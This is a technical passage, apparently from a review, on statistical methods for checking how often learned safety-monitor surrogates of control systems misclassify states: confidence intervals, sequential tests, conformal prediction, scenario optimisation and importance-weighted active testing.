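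Suppose the surrogate gives a state a score of 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative. The strangeness values are then 0.45 for positive and 0.55 for negative. If 2% of the calibration states were at least as strange as 0.45 and 1% at least as strange as 0.55, the prediction has 99% confidence but only 2% credibility. The low credibility means that the surrogate rarely gives a correct label a score this low. A simple linear classifier learns which combinations of confidence and credibility tend to accompany mistakes. According to the 2023 tutorial, the labeled states used to train this classifier must be independent of the surrogate's training set. A surrogate usually makes too few mistakes on its own training states for the classifier to learn from them.

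In the partial-observability study, the surrogates received only noisy, incomplete measurements of each system. Some predicted directly from the measurements, and others estimated the system's state first. On a model of two coupled oscillators, the direct surrogate made 81 mistakes in 10,000 test cases. The rejection rule caught all 81 but rejected 5.75% of all cases, or about seven for every mistake. This may be acceptable if a rejection only triggers a quick check, but less so if it stops a machine.

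### Active learning with rejected states

Researchers can also use the rejection rule to choose new training data. Cairoli and colleagues drew a pool of 50,000 unlabeled cases, labeled only those the rule rejected, and divided these between the training and calibration sets. At an average rejection rate of 11%, this would require about 5,500 labels instead of 50,000. After one round, the average rejection rate fell from 11% to 8% for the direct surrogates and from 9% to 6% for the two-step ones.

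Cairoli and colleagues also report detecting mistakes slightly better, but their counts are less encouraging for the direct surrogates. The table totals the results for five of the six systems, leaving out the neuron.

| Surrogates | Mistakes before and after | Undetected mistakes before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 638 → 638 | 26 → 45 |
| Two-step | 388 → 343 | 17 → 15 |

The direct surrogates made as many mistakes after active learning as before, and the rejection rule missed more of them. The pendulum accounts for most of the increase, from 21 undetected mistakes to 37. (The paper lists an accuracy of 99.47% for this surrogate after active learning, but its 306 mistakes in 10,000 cases imply 96.94%.) The two-step surrogates made fewer mistakes, and fewer went undetected. A lower rejection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that active learning made a monitor safer.

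The added cases were deliberately difficult, so the training and calibration data no longer followed the original distribution, and the method's conformal guarantees lost their theoretical basis. Cairoli and colleagues still drew the test set from the original distribution, so their counts measure performance on the intended mix of cases.

Active learning also has the same weakness as the rejection rule, because it selects states for labeling only where the surrogate appears uncertain. If the surrogate confidently classifies an entire region of positive states as negative, the rule may never select any of them. Backward simulation from the unsafe set could reach such a region, and a large uniform sample might find it by chance.

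### Why the final test needs fresh states

All of these methods can introduce reuse bias if the developer uses the labels of a test set to improve the surrogate. A surrogate retrained on the misses from a test set could pass a second test on the same states just by memorizing them. The independent set of 10,000 states in the 2017 neuron experiment is therefore better evidence than a repeat of the earlier tests would have been.

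Choosing a threshold causes the same problem, although it changes only one number. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold just far enough to remove every miss from a test set with P positive states. The threshold is then the lowest score among those P states. A new positive state from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the P + 1 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and becomes a miss is

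1/(P + 1).

This procedure becomes more misleading as positive states become rarer. The quadcopter's uniform test set had 7,219 positive states, so the expected miss rate among new positive states would be about 0.014%, or roughly one miss in another 10,000 uniform draws. The apparent rate of zero is therefore only slightly too low. With only ten positive states in the test set, the apparent rate would still be zero, but the expected miss rate among new positive states would be 1/11, or about 9%.

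In 2017, Phan and colleagues chose thresholds using the same 10,000 test states on which they reported their results, partly by inspecting the plots. Their figures show what trade-offs are possible, but a new sample would probably give slightly worse results. It is safer to choose the threshold, the rejection rule and the number of retraining rounds on separate labeled states, and then test the finished surrogate once on new states drawn from the target distribution. If the developer uses the misses from that test for more retraining, the next version needs a new test set, because the old one has become training data.

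## How many uniform test states does a reliable guarantee need?

A few thousand uniform test states can be enough to show that a surrogate's overall miss rate is below about 0.2%, if they include few or no misses. But when positive states are rare, a surrogate can miss most of them and still have a low overall miss rate, so a useful guarantee may require millions of uniform draws.

### Intervals for small error rates

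Suppose a surrogate misses k of n independent test states. The most familiar confidence interval extends a few standard errors to either side of the observed rate, k/n. If k is 0, the estimated standard error is also 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. That interval is too narrow, because a surrogate with a small but nonzero miss rate will often have no misses in a test.

Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate r instead of from the observed rate. It contains every r for which

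|k/n − r| ≤ z√(r(1 − r)/n),

where z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With k = 0, this simplifies to r ≤ z²/(n + z²). For 10,000 states the upper limit is 0.066%, so a surrogate with no misses in 10,000 uniform draws could still plausibly miss one state in 1,500.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. At 99% confidence, its upper limit is the miss rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses in n states is 0.5%. With k = 0, the limit solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.005, which gives 0.053% for 10,000 states. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, class this method as conservatively valid, meaning that the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is. Wilson's interval achieves the stated probability only approximately. Clopper-Pearson is therefore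 the safer choice for a safety claim, even though its upper limit is lower than Wilson's here.

The choice of interval matters less once a test has produced some misses. For 20 misses in 10,000 states, Wilson's interval runs from 0.113% to 0.353% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from about 0.104% to 0.346%.

A tester who needs only an upper limit on the miss rate can put all of the permitted error probability on that side. If n states produce no misses, the limit is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 3/n at 95%. Measuring a small rate precisely takes far more states than showing that it is small, because the precision depends on the number of misses found. Estimating a miss rate of 0.2% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 misses and therefore about 192,000 states.

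### The sequential test

These intervals assume that the tester fixed n in advance. A tester who keeps adding states until the upper limit looks good will be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies. Wald's sequential probability ratio test is designed to allow a decision after every new state. Phan and colleagues used it in 2018 to certify surrogates for four of their six systems.

To certify an overall miss rate of at most 0.2%, they set a margin of δ = 0.001 on either side and compared a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.3%. After t states without a miss and f misses, the data are more probable under the higher rate than under the lower one by a factor of

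(0.997/0.999)ᵗ × (0.003/0.001)ᶠ.

Each state without a miss lowers this ratio by about 0.2%, and each miss triples it. The test certifies the surrogate once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects it once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α and β are the permitted chances of the two kinds of wrong verdict. Phan and colleagues set both to 0.01, so the limits were 1/99 and 99. A surrogate with no misses reaches the lower limit after

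t = ln 99 / ln(0.999/0.997) = 4.595/0.002004 ≈ 2,293 states.

The published counts are all multiples of 100, so Phan and colleagues probably checked the ratio after every 100 states. This explains why 2,300 recurs in their results. Eight of the 24 miss-rate tests ended with a certificate at exactly 2,300 states, which means those surrogates had missed nothing. Each miss adds about 549 states, so we can also work out from the other counts how many misses occurred before certification.

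| Misses before certification | States needed | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,293 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 2,843 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 3,392 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 3,941 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 7,236 | 7,300 |
| 23 | 14,925 | 15,000 |

The method saves the most labels when the surrogate is poor. A support vector machine for the quadcopter failed the test for 99.7% accuracy after only 200 states. Across both kinds of test, 45 of the 48 tests reached a verdict within 10,000 states.

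A certificate for "at most 0.2%" is strong evidence against miss rates of 0.3% or more, but not against rates just above 0.2%, because the 1% error limit applies only outside the margin. A surrogate with a true miss rate of 0.3% has about a 1% chance of passing. By Wald's approximation, that chance rises to about 6% at a rate of 0.25% and roughly a third at exactly 0.2%. Halving δ would help by narrowing the margin, but it would double the minimum number of states to about 4,600.

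### Certificates from balanced samples

Phan and colleagues ran these tests on balanced samples, in which half the states were positive, so the certificates apply to that mix and not to uniform states. If misses make up at most 0.2% of a balanced sample, the surrogate misses at most 0.4% of the positive states in it. If positive states in a uniform sample were equally difficult, the overall miss rate would be at most 0.05% for the pendulum, where 12.5% of uniform draws are positive, but could be as high as 0.29% for the quadcopter, where 72% are. A quadcopter surrogate could therefore pass the balanced test but exceed the 0.2% limit on uniform states.

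The accuracy certificates have a similar problem. If a 0.3% error on balanced states were all false alarms, the surrogate would misclassify 0.6% of the negative states. Its accuracy on uniform pendulum states, most of which are negative, could then be about 99.5%, below the certified 99.7%.

Even these conversions are rough, because backward simulation doesn't draw positive states uniformly. Running the sequential test on uniform draws would avoid this problem and, for most of these surrogates, would need only a few thousand more labels.

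### Sampling inside the set called safe

A monitor's user may instead be most interested in how likely a state is to be unsafe when the surrogate classifies it as safe (negative). This rate is the number of misses divided by the number of states classified as negative. The pendulum network with 20 misses classified 8,767 test states as negative, so its rate was 0.23%.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test this rate directly. Their surrogates are neural networks that estimate how close a system will come to failure under the best possible control. States with an estimate above a chosen threshold form the set S that the surrogate calls safe. Lin and Bansal draw N independent states from S, discarding any draws that fall outside it, and simulate the system from each one using the controller that the network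 implies. If k of the simulations end in failure, they choose ε so that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of test states, at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe. The bound is also conservative, since a better controller might have avoided some of the failures.

If no simulation fails, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, this requires 4,603 states. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which raises the number to 36,823. Reducing the chance of a wrong guarantee from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10¹⁶ therefore takes only eight times as many states. Keeping β at 0.01 and dividing ε by eight would require about the same number.

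Their main example has nine variables, the positions and headings of three cars that must not collide. An earlier method could certify only a region in which no sampled state had failed, so it couldn't accept a lower safety level to get a larger region. It gave a safe volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. Accepting a level of 99.974% raised the certified volume to 0.81. This made the region 45% larger but raised the permitted failure rate 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. Whether the larger region is worth the higher failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do.

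The bound holds for a set S chosen before the test. Trying many thresholds on the same simulations and keeping the most favourable one creates the selection problem that affects any reused test set. One remedy is to list the thresholds in advance and divide β among them. When β is as small as 10⁻¹⁶, the problem is negligible, because testing even 1,000 thresholds without dividing β gives a combined error chance of at most 10⁻¹³.

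### Split conformal prediction

The methods so far estimate how often a surrogate is wrong. Conformal prediction instead replaces the surrogate's single label with a set of labels that should omit the correct one at no more than a chosen rate.

Cairoli and colleagues describe the split version in their 2023 tutorial. It uses the same strangeness values as their rejection rule, with a fixed error rate ε:

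1. Train the surrogate on one part of the labeled data and keep the rest as a calibration set of n states.
2. For each calibration state, record the strangeness of its correct label (1 minus the surrogate's score for it).
3. For a new state, calculate the strangeness of "positive" and of "negative".
4. Keep each label unless its strangeness is among the highest fraction ε of the calibration values.

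With 999 calibration states and ε = 1%, a label stays in the set if ten or more calibration values equal or exceed its own. If the new state comes from the same distribution as the calibration states, its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so the method wrongly drops that label at most 1% of the time. This bound holds however inaccurate the surrogate is, but a poor surrogate produces more sets that contain both labels, and the user learns nothing from those sets.

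The 1% is an average over calibration sets as well as new states, so the error rate for a particular calibration set may be higher. With 999 calibration states, the actual error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across calibration sets. A tester who wants 99% confidence about one particular set can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.9%.

The average also covers both classes, so a method that always returned "negative" could meet a 1% limit when positive states are rare. Cairoli and colleagues therefore recommend a label-conditional version for unbalanced data, which compares each possible label only with calibration states that have that label. The 1% limit then applies to each class separately.

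With P positive calibration states, this version can rule out "positive" at the 1% level only if 1/(P + 1) is at most 1%, so P must be at least 99. (The tutorial's version breaks ties at random, which makes this limit slightly inexact.) If one uniform draw in a thousand is positive, collecting 99 positive states would take about 99,000 draws. With ten positive states, every set would include "positive", so the monitor could never classify a state as safe.

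### The link to scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation, a method from control engineering, finds the best design that satisfies a constraint in all N random scenarios, or in all but k of them, and then bounds the chance that the design will violate the constraint in a new scenario. Suppose the design is the lowest threshold that is at least as high as every strangeness value. Discarding the k highest values makes the next highest the threshold. Split conformal prediction picks its threshold in the same way. In the example above, both methods discard nine of the 999 values and use the tenth highest.

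Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation in this way. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) shows that the two methods produce identical sets when their parameters match. But people often use them for different guarantees. For 1,047 samples and a 5% error rate, Dietrich and colleagues' scenario program discarded only six samples, because it had to keep the error below 5% with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Conformal prediction would discard 51, because it guarantees 5% only on average.

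### A disputed derivation

Lin and Bansal also derived their safety bound from conformal prediction, and two later papers reject that derivation. Conformal prediction requires the user to fix the error rate before seeing the calibration data, but Lin and Bansal set it to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of failures they observed among the N calibration states.

Coppola and Mazo use an example with two calibration states to show what can go wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is 30% and a tester wants to know whether it is at most 20%. For a suitable setting, the conformal set is "safe" unless both calibration states fail, in which case it is "safe or unsafe". The theorem guarantees that at least 4% of calibration sets will give a conformal set that is right at least 80% of the time. This holds because both states fail in 9% of calibration sets, and "safe or unsafe" is always right.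 But in the other 91%, the conformal set is "safe", and a tester who took that to mean a failure rate of at most 20% would be wrong.

This criticism doesn't change Lin and Bansal's numbers, because their inequality gives the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which is valid without conformal prediction for any fixed set S and fresh independent test states. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method. The criticism does undermine Lin and Bansal's statement that the safe fraction of S follows a beta distribution, because that fraction is a fixed number for a given S and only the estimate varies from one test to another.

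Dietrich and colleagues also worked out what a valid conformal bound would require. They divided β among all K + 1 possible failure counts in a test of K states, because the count isn't known in advance. They compared the two methods over 50 trials on the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, with β = 10⁻⁹. Here the error is the chance that the system ends up outside its predicted region.

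| Test states | Average holdout bound | Average conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The conformal bound was 24% higher with 1,500 states and 15% higher with 15,000. For a finished surrogate and fresh test states, counting the failures and applying the binomial formula is simpler and gives a tighter bound. Conformal prediction is still useful for adjusting a surrogate's output, which a holdout test doesn't do.

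### Two applications

In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) applied Lin and Bansal's method to larger systems. They trained safety networks partly on approximate answers from model predictive control, which simulates many control sequences and picks the best. They then looked for the largest set they could certify as 99.9% safe, with β = 10⁻¹⁶, and estimated its share of the state space from a million uniform draws.

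| System | Variables | Certified share, earlier training method | Certified share, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 13 | 71.26% | 93.69% |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.08% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.21% | 97.14% |

The binomial bound doesn't depend on the number of variables, so 36,823 test states without a failure would certify a 40-variable system just as well as a 7-variable one. This is a major advantage over grid methods.

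Feng and colleagues also used the racing car's network to override an unsafe controller. The car completed 30 simulated runs of 25 seconds each without a collision, whereas the unsafe controller crashed in every run. This is a clear improvement, but 30 runs without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to 9.5%.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) studied a simulated car overtaking another on a two-way road. A learned safety policy takes over whenever the ordinary controller seems about to cause a crash. They used conformal prediction on 10,000 states to decide how early the policy should take over. Each state came from a different simulated trajectory, to avoid dependence between neighbouring states.

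The ordinary controller crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. Five separately trained safety networks, each used alone, reduced this to between 2% and 22%, with an average of 8%. An ensemble of all five reduced it to 4%. The ensemble's two failures are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so we can't tell from these trials whether it was safer than the average single network.

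The calibration states came from trajectories with a different switching rule from the final one, which Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge could invalidate the first guarantee. They therefore propose a second test on fresh trajectories under the final rule. The proof for this test sets the error rate from the observed failures, the step that Coppola and Mazo reject. A tester could instead apply the Clopper-Pearson limit to the same trajectories.

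### When positive states are rare

Suppose 0.01% of states are positive and the surrogate misses a tenth of them. Its overall miss rate is 0.001%, and the chance that 10,000 uniform draws contain no miss is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 90%.

About 37% of such test sets would contain no positive states. A test with no errors would correctly show that the overall miss rate is below 0.053%, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the surrogate can identify unsafe states.

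The sequential test would almost always certify an error rate of at most 0.2% even for a surrogate that labels every state safe, because only 0.01% of states are unsafe. Sampling only the states it calls safe wouldn't expose the problem either, because those states make up the whole state space.

A guarantee about the miss rate among positive states depends on how many of them the test contains. The table shows what a tester could conclude from 10,000 uniform draws if they contained the expected number of positive states and the surrogate missed none. The last column gives the number of draws needed to find 459 positive states on average. If the surrogate misses none of those 459, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that it misses at most 1% of all positive states.

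| Share positive | Positive states expected in 10,000 draws | 99% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on miss rate among positives | Draws needed for 459 positive states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1,250 | 0.42% | 3,672 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.2% | 45,900 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 41% | 459,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.5% | 4,590,000 |

For the pendulum, 10,000 uniform draws are more than enough. But when only one state in a thousand is positive, a test of that size can't rule out that the surrogate misses 40% of the positive states.

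Millions of draws are feasible with a fast simulator. In one test of the three-car system, Lin and Bansal simulated 3,684,118 states and found 731 failures. A slow oracle makes this many draws impractical. The plasma solver that took 10.2 seconds per case would need about a year and a half to label 4.59 million states on one processor. It would spend nearly all of that time on negative states, so a tester with a slow oracle needs a way to draw positive states more often and correct for the skew afterwards.

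## How can rare misses be measured without biasing the estimate?

A tester can draw test states from a distribution other than the target, as long as the sampling distribution is known. Weighting each result by the target density divided by the sampling density removes the bias, so the tester can make most oracle calls where misses are likely. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but misses that the surrogate makes with high confidence limit the reduction.

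### Weighting the test results

Suppose a tester draws n states from a sampling distribution q and averages L(s)p(s)/q(s), the loss times the importance weight. By the identity behind importance-weighted training, this average is unbiased:

E_q[L(s)p(s)/q(s)] = ∫ p(s)L(s) ds = R_p(f).

In testing, the surrogate is already fixed, so a flexible network has no chance to ignore the weights.

The identity holds only if q(s) is above zero wherever p(s)L(s) is, which is called the coverage condition. If q can never draw certain misses, the estimate falls short by exactly their share of the target distribution, and the test results won't reveal the shortfall. When L counts only misses, q can leave out states that the surrogate classifies as positive, because those can't be misses. It has to cover all the others, since the tester doesn't know which of them are misses. A simple precaution is to draw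 a fixed share of the test states from p itself; with a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10.

The variance of the weighted average is

(1/n)(∫ p(s)²L(s)²/q(s) ds − R_p(f)²).

If L is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the integral equals the miss rate times the average weight of the missed states. For a rare miss, the number of labels needed is therefore roughly proportional to that average weight. The test needs about a tenth as many labels as a uniform one if the average weight is 0.1, and about fifty times as many if it is 50. Large weights on correctly labeled states don't increase the integral, because the loss on those states is zero.

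The ideal q would draw only misses, in proportion to p. Every weight would then equal the miss rate, so a single draw would give it exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing all the misses, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

### Stratified testing

The easiest way to choose q is to divide the state space into groups, or strata, using the surrogate's scores. Scoring a state takes little compute, so a tester can score millions of uniformly sampled states and estimate the size of each group almost exactly. The oracle then labels a random sample from each group.

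Suppose the scores divide the states as follows:

| Group | Share of states | Share of the group that are misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 99% | 0.001% |
| Doubtful, but called safe | 0.5% | 2% |
| Called positive | 0.5% | none possible |

The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001% + 0.005 × 2%, or about 0.011%. About 91% of the misses are in the doubtful group. The tester doesn't know the last column and has 10,000 oracle calls to estimate it.

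With uniform testing, the expected number of misses is 1.1, and the relative standard error (the standard error divided by the true rate) is about 95%. The alternative is to sample the first two groups separately, estimate the miss share m in each, and combine them:

overall miss rate = 0.99 × m(confident) + 0.005 × m(doubtful).

This is importance weighting with one weight per group. The table compares several ways of dividing the 10,000 calls.

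| Calls to confident / doubtful group | Relative standard error | Chance of finding a confident miss | Amount that one such miss adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 95% | 9% | 0.010% |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 41% | 5% | 0.020% |
| 8,173 / 1,827 | 35% | 8% | 0.012% |
| 100 / 9,900 | 285% | 0.1% | 0.99% |

The third row shows the best possible split, called Neyman allocation. It makes the number of calls to each group proportional to the group's share of states times √(m(1 − m)), the standard deviation of the group's results. This split would need about 121,000 calls to reach a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 910,000 for uniform testing.

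In the last row, the tester concentrates too heavily on the doubtful states, so each confident state has a weight of 99. Nearly every test would give an estimate close to 0.010%, but about one in a thousand would include a confident miss and give an estimate of around 1%, ninety times too high. The estimate is still unbiased because these rare high estimates offset the slightly low ones from all the other tests.

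### The limit set by confident misses

Confident misses make up 9% of all misses in this example, but under the equal split they account for 95% of the variance. If the confident group had no misses, the tester could put all 10,000 calls into the doubtful group and get a relative standard error of 7%. The tester can't assume this, because the test is partly meant to check it.

The best split also depends on miss shares that are unknown in advance. A small pilot sample would almost certainly find no confident misses. If the tester used that result in the formula, the confident group's estimated standard deviation would be zero and it would get no further calls. It is safer to set a minimum number of calls for each group before starting.

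Stratification also helps less with a guarantee than with an estimate. If 5,000 calls on the confident group find no misses, the 99% upper limit on that group's miss share is 0.092%. The group makes up 99% of the states, so this alone allows an overall miss rate of about 0.091%. A uniform test of 10,000 states that found one miss would give an upper limit of 0.066%. The equal split therefore gives a better estimate in this example but a worse upper limit, because it uses fewer calls on the confident group.

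Choosing better groups would help more than dividing the samples better among the existing ones. If a second, independently trained surrogate gave different predictions for some states where the first was confident, the tester could put those states in a separate group and sample them heavily.

### The LURE estimator

With strata, the tester decides in advance how many states to draw from each group. A more flexible method chooses states one at a time, using the labels so far to pick the next one. This makes the correction harder, because a labeled state can't be chosen again and the probabilities change at every step.

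Farquhar and colleagues solved this problem with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, the reweighted average in their active-learning experiments. Start with a pool of N unlabeled states drawn from p, of which the oracle will label M. At step m, N − m + 1 states remain, and the tester picks state i with probability q(i). The estimate is the average of v(m) times the loss over the M labeled states, where

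v(m) = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q(i)) − 1).

LURE is derived from a simpler estimate made at each step. The loss of the newly chosen state, divided by Nq(i), has an expected value of the total loss of the remaining states divided by N. Adding the losses already observed, also divided by N, gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss. A plain average of these estimates over all M steps is also unbiased, but it gives early picks more influence than later ones. LURE evens this out by giving later steps more weight, which usually lowers the variance. If every remaining state is equally likely to be picked, or if the oracle labels the whole pool, every observed loss has a weight of 1.

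Suppose a pool has four states and one is a miss, so the true miss rate is 0.25. The tester labels two of them, picked one at a time. On the first pick, the miss has a 70% chance of being chosen and each of the other states has a 10% chance. On the second pick, the remaining states keep the same relative chances.

- If the miss comes first, its weight is 0.571 and the estimate is 0.286. This happens 70% of the time.
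- If it comes second, its weight is 0.429 and the estimate is 0.214. This happens 23.3% of the time.
- Otherwise the estimate is 0.

The mean is 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.233 × 0.214 = 0.25, which is the correct value. The unweighted average would be 0.5 whenever the test found the miss, and its mean over all tests would be 0.467.

Like ordinary importance weighting, LURE requires every remaining state to have some chance of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with a small probability ε and otherwise following the tester's preferred rule.

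For a surrogate with an oracle, the pool can be very large because unlabeled states take almost no compute to generate. If N is in the millions and M is 10,000, v(m) is close to the ordinary importance weight, 1/(Nq(i)), and LURE's correction for picking without replacement has little effect. But the pool's size still limits the estimate's precision. A million uniform states from the stratified example would contain about 110 misses, so even labeling every state would leave a relative standard error of 9.5%.

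### Active testing in practice

Kossen and colleagues used LURE to test trained models with fewer labels. Their method picks each input with probability proportional to its expected loss, as predicted by a second model. (They call this second model a surrogate, but we call it a guide here to avoid confusion with the model under test.) When measuring accuracy, for example, the expected loss is the guide's estimate of the chance that the tested model's label is wrong.

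The choice of guide made a large difference. In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on only 250 clothing pictures. Guiding the test by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than random testing. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best guide tried, apparently because it made different mistakes. On larger datasets, the guide was an ensemble of networks like the one under test. Active testing then needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

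Kossen and colleagues also compared predicted and actual losses on CIFAR-100. The tested network's own uncertainty underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude, because the network was confident but wrong. The ensemble avoided most of these underestimates. To limit the effect of the rest, they gave every image a minimum chance of being picked.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reduces the computation the method needs by showing the guide a few labeled examples once and never retraining it. A guide with 7 billion parameters could help test a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random testing, with a median reduction of 32%. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter guide did poorly, which the paper attributes to the dataset's many wrong labels.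 A wrong label can look like a confident mistake by the tested model, so this may be the same problem of rare, heavily weighted losses.

Both studies measure success mainly by the median squared error over many repeated tests, which understates the error when misses are rare. Under the equal split in the stratified example, 95% of tests would find no confident miss, and the typical error would be about 10% of the true rate. The few tests that do find one have much larger errors, which raise the root-mean-square error to 41% but have little effect on the median.

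The language-model paper also proposes estimating the error from a single test by resampling the weighted losses many times and measuring how much their average varies. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee. It also can't account for a kind of miss that the test never found, so it would often underestimate the error when misses are rare.

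*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also uses strata, and approximates the best split of labels among them while keeping the estimate unbiased for the whole pool. It compares this method with two versions of LURE on four benchmarks, with a budget of 100 labels, and reports mean squared error, which includes the rare bad estimates.

### Correcting with cheap predictions

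Another way to reduce the variance is to draw test states from p as usual and use cheap predictions to cancel some of the noise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply this method, known as control variates, to robots and self-driving cars. They combine a few expensive real-world measurements F with many simulator results G:

estimate = average of (F − βG) over n paired tests + average of βG over k simulator-only tests.

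The G terms cancel on average, so a poor simulator doesn't bias the result. With the best choice of β, the variance is

(1/n)(1 − (k/(k + n))ρ²)Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. If ρ is 0.9 and k is much larger than n, the variance falls by about 81%. (Estimating β from the same data adds a very small bias, which separate data would remove.)

In surrogate testing, F would be the loss according to the oracle, and G would be a prediction of that loss from the surrogate's score. This works badly for rare misses. In the stratified example, even knowing each group's exact miss share would give a ρ² of only about 0.018, because 98% of the doubtful states are not misses, so the relative standard error would fall only from 95.4% to 94.5%. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes and known failure modes need separate testing.

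Control variates could still be combined with unequal sampling. Because F − βG can be negative, a tester could no longer sample in proportion to the loss. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that the greedy choice at each step for such a quantity is to sample in proportion to its absolute value.

### Failure probabilities and surrogate error

Engineers have long used similar methods to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail under random conditions. In the terms used here, this failure probability is the share of positive states under p. It is related to the surrogate's mistakes by

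failure probability = share called positive + overall miss rate − overall false-alarm rate,

with all rates measured as shares of all states. The pendulum network in the first section called 1,233 of 10,000 states positive, with 20 misses and 3 false alarms, and 1,233 + 20 − 3 gives the correct 1,250.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) builds an estimator on this identity. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each state a predicted value and an uncertainty, and therefore a probability of failure. The method draws new states mainly where that probability is high, labels them with the oracle, retrains the surrogate and repeats. A slowly shrinking share of the draws comes from p, so the search for failure regions never stops. The final estimate is the surrogate's failure probability, computed from a very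 large number of draws that take little compute, plus a weighted correction based on the oracle's labels.

They tested it on four problems with two to five inputs, repeating each experiment ten times. On one test function with four separate failure regions, the five starting points missed three, but the method found all four within 45 oracle calls. For a metal shaft with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, its estimate came close to the reference value with fewer than 100 calls. The reference came from 50 million direct simulations, which would contain about 235 failures.

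The method also estimates the surrogate's error, defined as the average gap under p between its predicted failure probability and the true label of 0 or 1. This estimate needs no extra oracle calls, but it reuses the labeled states that trained the surrogate. Renganathan and Booth's proof that it is unbiased treats the surrogate as fixed. With their formula, the Gaussian process reproduces every training value exactly and has no uncertainty at those states. The estimated error is therefore zero, apart from rounding, however wrong the surrogate is elsewhere. The correction term in the failure probability estimate vanishes for the same reason.

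This is the reuse bias that affects any test on training data. The reported failure probabilities may still be right, since the surrogates in these experiments seem to have been very accurate, but the correction couldn't have made up for an inaccurate surrogate. Setting aside fresh oracle calls for the correction would make the proof valid but reduce the savings.

### Errors near the failure boundary

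Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, explain why a surrogate can be inaccurate over most of the state space and still give a good estimate of the failure probability. Their oracle returns a safety margin g, and the system fails if g is zero or less. An error of 0.3 doesn't change the label where g is 5, but it may where g is 0.1. Errors therefore matter only near the part of the failure boundary that the sampling distribution q covers.

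The error of the final estimate is bounded by two terms. One is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of test states grows. The other comes from states that the surrogate mislabels, and more sampling doesn't reduce it. If the probability under q of landing within a margin τ of the boundary is proportional to τ, this second term is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the surrogate's typical error under q. The bound assumes that p/q is bounded in the relevant region, so it doesn't protect against a failure region that q misses.

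The method starts with a neural network trained on states from p, then moves q towards the failure region in stages. At each stage, it picks new states for the oracle that are close to the estimated boundary but different from one another. The table gives the error of the average estimate over 50 runs, both for this method and for one that picks the new states at random.

| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Oracle calls without / with surrogate | Error, chosen states | Error, random states |
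|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-region test function | 2 | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 11,000 / 190 | 2.4% | 38.7% |
| Diffusion | 100 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 / 220 | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear heating | 100 | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,200 / 220 | 1.2% | 62.9% |
| Heat conduction | 100 | 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,200 / 220 | 0.8% | 42.5% |

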